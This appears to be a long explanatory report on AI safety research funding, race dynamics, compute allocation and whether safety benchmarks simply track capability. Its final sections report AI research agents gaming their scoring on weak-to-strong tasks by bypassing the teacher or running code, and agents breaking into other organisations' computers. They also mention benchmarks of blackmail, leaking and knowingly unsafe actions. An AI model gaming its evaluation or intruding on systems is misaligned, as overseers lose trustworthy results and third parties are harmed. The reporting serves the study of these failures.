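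Reporting failures matters in safety research because a company may rely on a method that others have quietly abandoned. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts, did worse than a simpler technique at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team said it would give the tool lower priority. It published this in a blog post, so researchers learned of it quickly.

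### Robot demonstrations

The same problem is more visible in robotics, because a video of a robot doing something new attracts investors and the press as well as reviewers. Whoever films the robot can choose which attempt to show. A robot that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. The video of that success would be genuine, but viewers wouldn't learn how many other attempts failed.

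Papers are more informative than videos, but they often still leave out important details. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, criticise the field's reliance on the success rate, the percentage of attempts in which the robot completes its task. They say papers commonly give this figure with little or no information about the number of attempts, the starting conditions, what counted as success or how the robot failed.

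If a robot succeeds in nine attempts out of ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The success rate also doesn't show how serious the failures are. A robot scores 90% whether its one failure in ten is putting a cup in the wrong place or spilling boiling tea on somebody. Kress-Gazit and colleagues want researchers to describe their robots' failures and the test conditions, and to include a proper statistical analysis.

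Conferences could require papers to include a table of failures, with the number that could have hurt someone. Every capability paper would then supply some safety data. This would be among the easiest ways to get more safety research in robotics, because laboratories already watch their robots fail, often hundreds of times, while developing a new skill. Researchers have little reason to volunteer the data as long as their competitors report only a success rate.

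### Does publication punish safety research?

Safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences has grown every year since 2021, and other researchers cite safety articles at least as often as AI articles in general. In this respect, safety research hasn't struggled as one would expect from the argument from incentives. Safety was an unfashionable and risky subject for a doctoral student to choose in 2019, but it had become a fairly conventional choice by 2026.

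Language models probably changed the incentives for safety research as well as its subject. They gave researchers systems that anyone could test and scores that reviewers could compare, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request. Interpretability fits this explanation less well, because it is the largest subfield in the conference count but seldom yields a better benchmark score. It does offer novelty, another of the values that Birhane and colleagues found most often.

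It is easier to defend the narrower claim that publication holds back safety results that are slow to obtain, negative or hard to score. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because counts of accepted papers leave out papers that were rejected or never written. ICLR makes most of its rejected submissions and their reviews public, so someone could test part of the claim. Suppose safety papers made up 8% of accepted papers. Their acceptance rate would be a third below average if they made up 12% of submissions, but above average if they made up 5%. Comparing acceptance rates for attacks and defences, or for positive and negative results, would be more informative still.

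### Impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. The following year it replaced the requirement with a checklist.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of the statements and found that authors raised subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, with varying detail and certainty. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all the papers at the conference and concluded that a rule requiring them needs the right incentives, clear guidance and open discussion of what authors write.

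Neither study shows that the rule changed anyone's research. Authors usually write the statement when they submit the paper, after choosing the project and finishing the experiments. Over time, the rule could have led authors to choose projects with the statement in mind, but the safety share at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together was still only 1% in 2022. Any effect on the amount of safety research was too small to see. This is a weak test, since only one of the three conferences had the rule, and its purpose was to make authors reflect, not to change their subject.

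ICML later adopted its own impact statement. Its 2024 instructions included a ready-made sentence for authors with nothing particular to report, to the effect that the work had many potential consequences but none that needed highlighting. Theorists can use the sentence instead of inventing far-fetched harms, but anyone else can also use it to meet the requirement in a few seconds.

### Safety and ethics as separate communities

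Researchers also write for the colleagues who will review and cite them, and those who study harm from AI belong to two communities, safety and ethics, that collaborate little. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected candidates with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to filter them. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

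Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1% were between researchers in the same community, compared with about half if the two communities had mixed at random. Even after five co-authorship steps, only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

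The division is real but less complete than 83.1% suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had work that matched both sets of keywords. The published percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent only if the calculation used two groups, so it must have either left out these mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. If it left them out, the 83.1% figure excludes half of the network, including the people most likely to connect the two communities.

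Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the safety and ethics communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two, but they still lie on 53% when the safety and ethics labels are randomly shuffled. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific authors and has little to do with a split between safety and ethics.

Two disagreements help explain the separation. Some ethics researchers argue that attention to speculative catastrophes diverts money and talent from helping people AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. If the first complaint is right, a larger budget for frontier safety could reduce other work that prevents harm, and a single figure for safety's share of research effort, covering both kinds of work, would not show the loss.

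The separation can also waste effort. Ethics researchers who work on transparency and safety researchers who work on interpretability both want to know why a model produced a given output, but they publish in different places and use different tests. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks with reviewers from both communities, and shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to both resist attacks and treat groups fairly. They presented the study at IASEAI, a conference founded to bring safety and ethics together, and noted that its call for papers still tended to put the two in separate tracks.

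## Why developers might spend too little on safety, and how much has been proposed

A company that builds AI systems or robots pays the full cost of its safety work, but much of the benefit goes to other people. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality, and it gives the company reason to prevent less harm than the public would want.

Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear $5 million through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. For society, the project is worth five times its cost, but the developer would lose $5 million by doing it.

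The same reasoning applies to a whole safety budget. A developer that considers only its own interest keeps spending until the last dollar saves it one dollar. Suppose the harm prevented grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the budget prevents twice the harm. A developer that bears a share p of the harm then spends p² of the amount that would be best for everyone. If it bears 30% of the harm, it spends only 9% of that amount. The shortfall would be smaller if returns diminished faster.

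Developers tend to bear a smaller share of the harm from the worst accidents than from less serious ones. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it. Someone injured by a household robot knows which company to sue, so robot makers probably bear more of the harm they cause than the developer of a model that helped somebody make a pathogen would.

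Capability research has external benefits too, since customers often gain more than they pay and competitors copy good ideas. Companies could therefore underfund both kinds of research, and externalities would make safety's share too small only if more of safety's benefit than of capability's goes to people other than the developer. That is plausible for preventing catastrophes but less so for fixing everyday faults, because a customer who keeps getting wrong answers can switch to another product.

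Competition makes the problem worse. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Even if all the companies agree that slowing down would be safer, none wants to go first. In 2025 OpenAI updated its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement described "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone, according to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

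### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this pressure with a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of n teams has a capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise succeeds.

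Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions, so a team gains little by skipping them when µ is large.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, all of them choose the same safety level. Cutting that level by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be less safe, which costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

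s = µ / (e × n).

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s = x / (e × n − e + 1).

If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up:

s = Δ / e.

If the leader were any safer than this, the runner-up would gain by taking more risk to overtake it. In all three cases, s is capped at 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, with µ = 1.5 and e = 1. The risk of disaster depends on what they know about these capabilities. If they know neither, both choose a safety level of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, the stronger team wins, and the risk is 25%. If each knows only its own, the stronger team chooses 0.6 and the weaker 0.45. The stronger team still wins, with a score of 0.6 to 0.45, but the risk rises to 40%. If they know both, the stronger team chooses a safety level of only 0.3, equal to its lead in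 capability. This gives it a score of 0.9, which the weaker team could match only by dropping every precaution, and the risk rises to 70%.

The next table averages the risk over all the capabilities the teams might have, with µ still at 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
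| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory riskier. When everyone's capabilities are known, extra teams also tend to narrow the gap between the top two. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats several others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

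Knowledge raises the danger because teams can tell when taking a risk would help them win. A team that knows it is weak can win only by neglecting safety, and a leader who sees a rival close behind neglects safety to stay ahead. This result assumes that teams cannot make agreements, so it does not apply directly to disclosures such as the records of pretraining loss that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November 2026. Those records were part of a proposal for common limits, which developers could hardly enforce without knowing each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, and they recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

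The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for real companies. The model also assumes that the race is a single contest and that every precaution slows a developer down. Most replies to the race argument reject one of these two assumptions.

### What rewards safety

Precautions may slow teams less than the model assumes. If each unit of safety slowed a team only half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. For two teams with e = 1, the risk would fall from 50% to 15% if each team knew only its own capability, and from 52% to 30% if both capabilities were known. Research that makes safeguards slow development less is therefore valuable even if it does not make them any stronger.

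Some safety work may even speed a company up by making its product usable. Factories keep humanoid robots in work cells partly because nobody has shown that the robots are safe elsewhere, so solving that problem would open a much larger market. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that reducing risks may be a precondition for sustaining rapid AI progress. Competition favours safety work that helps a company progress, but work on dangers that customers never notice is less likely to do so. An example of such a danger is a model that behaves well in ordinary use but would help a determined attacker.

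Customers and reputation also matter more in a long competition than in a single race, because a company that causes an accident today has to sell its products next year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes how reputation can work through recruitment (Amodei, 2026). When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

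Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices inadequate, so he thinks the bargain is a poor one. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If so, other companies could get a false impression of what attracts staff. Amodei's account of recruitment is first-hand, but he has a stake in the strategy, and his account doesn't show how much rivals' imitation reduces risk.

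Liability directly addresses the externality by making developers pay for harm to outsiders. If courts always made developers pay in full, the private benefit of safety would equal the public benefit. In practice, victims may be unable to prove what caused the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care but doesn't think liability alone is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees.

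### When a safeguard encourages more risk

A better safeguard can lead people to take more risks, as when drivers with better brakes go faster. Economists call this risk compensation. Suppose a new filter halves the harm from each use of a model, and the developer then sells the model to three times as many people. Total harm rises by 50%. It would have fallen if use had less than doubled. Even when total harm rises, the extra use may be worth it, since each user still benefits from a safer product.

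The race model can produce the same effect. Armstrong and colleagues did not include a shared safeguard, but adding one is simple. Suppose somebody gives every team a free safeguard that prevents a fraction q of disasters, whatever other precautions the team takes, and slows nobody down. If the teams know no capabilities and still take some precautions of their own, the chance that the winner's AI succeeds becomes

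µ × (1 − q) / (e × n).

A higher q makes this number smaller. In the two-team example, a safeguard that prevents 20% of disasters raises the risk of disaster from 25% to 40%. The safeguard makes each team's own precautions less valuable, and the teams cut them by so much that everyone is worse off. With a safeguard that prevents 80% of disasters, the teams drop their own precautions altogether, but the risk still falls from 25% to 20%.

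In the same model, cheaper precautions reduced the risk, so the effect of safety research depends on whether it makes careful work cheaper or substitutes for it. Substitutes are dangerous mainly when they are too weak to provide full protection on their own. An enforced minimum level of precaution would also prevent the increase in risk, because teams could not cut their own precautions in response to the safeguard.

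Risk compensation is a reason to check what companies do after a safety improvement, not to withhold all safety research. When a robot maker installs better collision sensors, the people nearby get the whole benefit only if it doesn't also raise the robots' speed limit.

### Should customers or capability research pay?

Extra compute for safety has to come from some other use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. The developer starts with 50% for capability, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. Without any change of policy, this period lasts 18 months.

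During the takeoff period, the danger at any moment is

[h + k × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S).

Here h is the risk from having a model of a given capability in use, and k is the risk from each further gain in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. Growth in S reduces all later risks by the same proportion. Adding up the risk over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

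Safety knowledge grows faster as the share of compute spent on safety rises, but with diminishing returns. At the starting share, half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for example because staff learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Moving compute from customers to safety research reduces the service customers get but doesn't delay new capabilities. Moving it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each capability but also exposes people to the risk at each level for longer. Gan calculates that each extra unit of safety compute reduces the hazard by 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

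But slower research also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research frees when it ends. If customers can use all of that compute, their share rises to 95% after the takeoff period, so each month of delay hurts them a lot and it is better to take safety compute from their current share. If they can use none of it, their share stays at 45%, delay hurts them little, and safety compute should also come from capability research. The two sources are equally good when customers can use 63.5% of compute after the takeoff period.

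This threshold assumes that a regulator limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff period. If the limit is 34.5%, customers have so little compute left that taking more would be very harmful, and capability research is the better source however much compute customers can use later. Capability research is also the better source if research starts with more than about 64% of compute. According to Gan, Anthropic's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which is above that level. But Gan also gives a range of 27–38% for the maximum share that paying customers could account for, and at 38% only 62% is left for everything else, just below that level.

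With the 11.5% limit, customers could fund a constant safety share of 14.8%. Using more of the safety compute early works better than a constant share, because early knowledge reduces all the danger that follows. When Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe without this policy, the policy lowers it to 51%, and when he assumes 25%, to 14%. The cumulative hazard falls by roughly half in both cases. Also allowing cuts to capability research would improve these results by less than one percentage point.

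These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not estimates of real risk. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40%, which is also the group's judgement. At that productivity, even the original 5% share produces enough knowledge by month 18 to cut the monthly danger by almost four fifths. The model therefore cannot be used to test whether safety research works. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumed, slowing capability research would by itself raise the chance of catastrophe, because the longer exposure would outweigh the extra learning.

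The developer in Gan's model also has no interests of its own, and the regulator can see and control how it uses its compute. Armstrong and colleagues instead assumed that every team serves only itself and that nobody can restrain it. Their model helps explain why a developer might spend too little on safety, while Gan's concerns what a regulator should do about it.

### The proposed shares

In 2024, the year after OpenAI's 20% pledge, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, once AI can fully automate software engineering, companies should use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

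The figures of a third and 25% measure different things, so the next table converts the two proposals to common bases. The conversion uses Gan's starting allocation for the proposal by Bengio and colleagues and treats their budget share as a share of compute.

| Allocation | Safety as share of all compute | Safety as share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting point | 5% | 9% |
| Gan's constant share, paid for by customers | 15% | 23% |
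| A third of research | 18% | 33% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 25% | 83% |

The AI Futures Project's plan is by far the most demanding, mainly because it cuts capability research so deeply. Anthropic's 6% of research compute is below all four figures in the last column, although the company's strict definition of safety work accounts for some of the difference.

None of these shares is based on a measurement of how much safety research is needed. The AI Futures Project offers 70% and 25% as examples, and would have regulators adjust them as they learn how quickly capabilities are advancing. Gan's 15% depends on the 11.5% limit on customers' losses. If capability research kept its 50% and a safety share of 25% were taken entirely from customers, they would lose about 25% of their service during the takeoff period by Gan's formula. A government willing to accept this loss could use the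 same model to justify the higher share.

The case for requiring some minimum share of compute for safety is stronger than the case for any particular figure. A shared rule reduces the competitive disadvantage of caution because every company it covers gives up the same proportion of compute. Setting a constant share before anyone knows how safety research will turn out can also have little downside. Gan found this for the technologies he tested, provided that safety work did not also advance capability.

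Fist and colleagues propose moving resources to safety when certain conditions are met, rather than setting aside a fixed share. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. Companies that crossed those thresholds would have incentives to move compute and staff from that work to safety research, measures to protect society, or wider use of existing AI. This avoids shifting resources before there is a clear danger, but regulators would have to recognise that a threshold had been crossed before companies were well past it.

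### The problem of relabelling

A company can meet a fixed safety share by relabeling projects. The imaginary laboratory described earlier, with 5 safety projects and 20 mixed ones out of 100, would meet a 25% minimum by counting the mixed ones as safety. An auditor might object, but the company knows its own work better, and many borderline cases are ambiguous.

The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that auditors enforce publication rather than try to judge each project's purpose. Companies would have to publish the results and nearly all the code from research that counts towards the minimum. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then pay for all of the compute but share the results with its competitors. The externality would discourage this cheating by making it a poor investment.

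If companies had to publish everything, they might also keep their newest models and methods out of safety experiments to protect their secrets, and they would then learn less about the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capability, and raise it only if the research proved useful.

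Even honest safety research can improve capability. To estimate the effect of its 25% minimum, the group assumes that the safety work helps capability as much as another 5% of compute would. That would double the effective compute for capability research from 5% to 10%. Publication doesn't prevent this gain but extends it to every company.

A rule about labels and publication also doesn't ensure good research. A company could meet its minimum with large, routine experiments that use a lot of chips but from which it learns little. It could also donate the compute to outside safety organisations, as the AI Futures Project would allow, and they might produce better research if they have the staff to use it.

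The same proposal describes an alternative that limits the danger directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk and enforce a ceiling, perhaps averaging 1% a month across three companies. A company could meet the ceiling in whatever way worked best, including by choosing a safer but less efficient design. But assessors would have to quantify a risk that nobody knows how to measure well, and companies would press them for low estimates. By December 2026, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, was arguing on the group's behalf for caps on the compute that companies use for AI research and development.

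### Slowing down to make time

Safety research can also catch up if capability research slows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risk "has time to keep up". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development in about the summer of that year and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

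Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models could not yet deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to study those dangers. Today's models can, so he believes even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time for alignment, interpretability, testing and better-run operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

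His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including China's. None of these steps sets the share of resources that goes to safety. In Gan's model, part of the learning continues without dedicated compute, so extra time helps even if that share stays the same. In reality, a company could use much of the delay to improve its products or store up ideas for the next model.

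Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and a Chinese newspaper called it an attempt to hold China back. Some readers saw the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's planned public offering. A leading company might also benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. These motives don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to prefer commitments that outsiders can check.

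In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation. One would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if the company kept it up throughout, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

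These delays are all far shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for, although his other principles might lengthen them. Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. He favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the pause to negotiate a slowdown with China lasting many years. His estimates come from the AI Futures Project's own model and are very uncertain, but they show how much the form of a pause matters. By his calculation, delaying one large pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

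## Do safety results keep pace with capability results?

As AI models become more capable, they score better on some safety tests and worse on others. In 2026 automated researchers made rapid progress on a few narrow safety problems, but AI agents also broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Whether safety keeps pace with capability therefore depends on which safety property one measures, and how.

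### Which safety scores rise with capability

A larger model may score higher on a safety test even though nobody did any safety research. A company that advertises this higher score as safety progress is "safetywashing". In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested which safety benchmarks make this possible.

The researchers first reduced each model's capability to one number. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with more widely spread scores did not count for more. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most across the models. This sum, the capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, which means that models good at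 one test were usually good at the others.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in safety. The two ranks differ by one place for four of the models, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68, so a safety test with a similar correlation to capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

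| Safety test | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers more questions about long texts correctly (used in research on overseeing stronger models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Repeats fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judge prefers | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups more equally in decisions | 0.33 |
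| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists more prompts meant to get past its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's own opinion less often | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knows less that could help someone make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. Training compute predicted many of these scores about as well, so a developer could have raised them just by using more compute. The weapons benchmark had a strong negative correlation with capability, which shows that the hazard is growing, not that safeguards are failing. The correlation is negative almost by definition, because the benchmark counts dangerous knowledge as unsafe and a more capable model knows more about most subjects.

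The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One measure of this, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, but another, the Brier score, had one of 0.96. For a model that always states the same confidence, the Brier score in its simplest form is

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy),

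and lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and claims 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. One that is right 90% of the time but claims 99% scores 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10. The second model is overconfident, yet its Brier score is far better because it makes fewer mistakes. A company that compared the two models by Brier score would report an improvement in calibration when calibration had become worse.

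### What a high or a low correlation implies

If a safety score rises with capability, ordinary development will probably improve it. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve, which would make good use of safety's small share of research. This correlation also weakens the complaint that safety gets too little separate research, at least for problems such as models repeating common misconceptions.

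A high correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't show that models will become safe enough, or soon enough, because it measures only whether more capable models score higher on safety, not by how much. Suppose five models, in order of capability, resist 90.0%, 90.1%, 90.2%, 90.3% and 90.4% of attacks. The correlation is 1, yet almost one attack in ten still succeeds against the best model. A test may also miss the danger that matters. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model recognises moral norms, but a model can recognise a norm and still break it.

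A low correlation means that greater capability has done little to improve the safety property being tested, so improving it probably takes separate work. However, a badly made test whose results are mostly chance would also have a low correlation, and Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. If the test is sound, a negative correlation is the most worrying result, because safety researchers then have to make progress just to keep safety from getting worse as capability grows.

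The correlations may partly reflect safety research itself. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary of the study, a reader pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety work. A funder who concluded from the high correlations that capability gains alone would solve a problem might therefore stop paying for safety research that was helping. Members of the team agreed that the figures describe one set of models and may not last. TruthfulQA scores, for example, had correlated less with capability among weaker models. They expected a similar change for sycophancy, one of the worst results, which would eventually improve as models became more capable.

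The study's results for 27 base models partly address the reader's objection. Developers do most of their safety training later, when they turn base models into assistants, but the correlation with capability was already 0.70 for TruthfulQA and −0.66 for sycophancy.

### Newer tests on agents

Most of the language tests in the 2024 study asked models to answer questions or write text. Agents can do more harm because they use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They found that the link between safety scores and capability depended heavily on how the scores were calculated.

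In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The benchmark's headline score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly labeled safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. How closely safety appears to follow capability can therefore depend on which score is calculated from the same answers.

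F1 also does not directly count safe records that are correctly labelled. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe scores 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results score lower than this, although all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

Safety rankings differed between benchmarks. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but it was the worst of the 18 at recognising safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model may have scored well partly because it couldn't do the tasks.

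Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and good behaviour was −0.44 with 21 models but −0.16 with 40. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 with 21 models and 0.34 with 41. Both changes could be due to chance. Given such swings, the 2024 study's language results also call for caution, because they rest on fewer than 30 models of each kind. Wang and colleagues, who are independent researchers, ran each model once per benchmark and describe their analyses as exploratory.

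*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks. It reports early evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. In several benchmarks, agents recognised that an action was unsafe but took it anyway, as some robot-control systems do. Instructions to behave safely usually reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%.

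All these correlations come from comparing stronger and weaker models, often from the same year. They suggest how a safety property will change as models become more capable, but they don't measure how fast safety research advances.

### Automated research on a problem with a clear score

The best recent evidence of fast safety progress comes from experiments in which AI systems did the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied the problem earlier. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the technical account in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

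The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The gap is the difference between the teacher's score and the score that the student, a stronger model, reaches when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of this gap. The copies of Claude recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the student could reach at most 80% (invented figures), the researchers' method would bring the student to 64.6% and Claude's to 79.4%.

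The conditions were not equal. Claude's agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in about 112. The people tuned known methods, while Claude could invent new ones and submit any number of answers for scoring. But an hour of Claude's work cost only $22, and being able to buy so many hours is much of the attraction.

A greater limitation is that the methods did not always work elsewhere. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. Another recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had recovered 78% of the gap. The method that reached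 97% may therefore never have been tested at that scale.

The agents also tried to cheat. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On the coding task, another ran the program instead of having the model judge whether it worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts. They had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score, and Anthropic says that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

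### Ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, made-up facts and obedience to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model. Every method got about half an hour of training on one chip.

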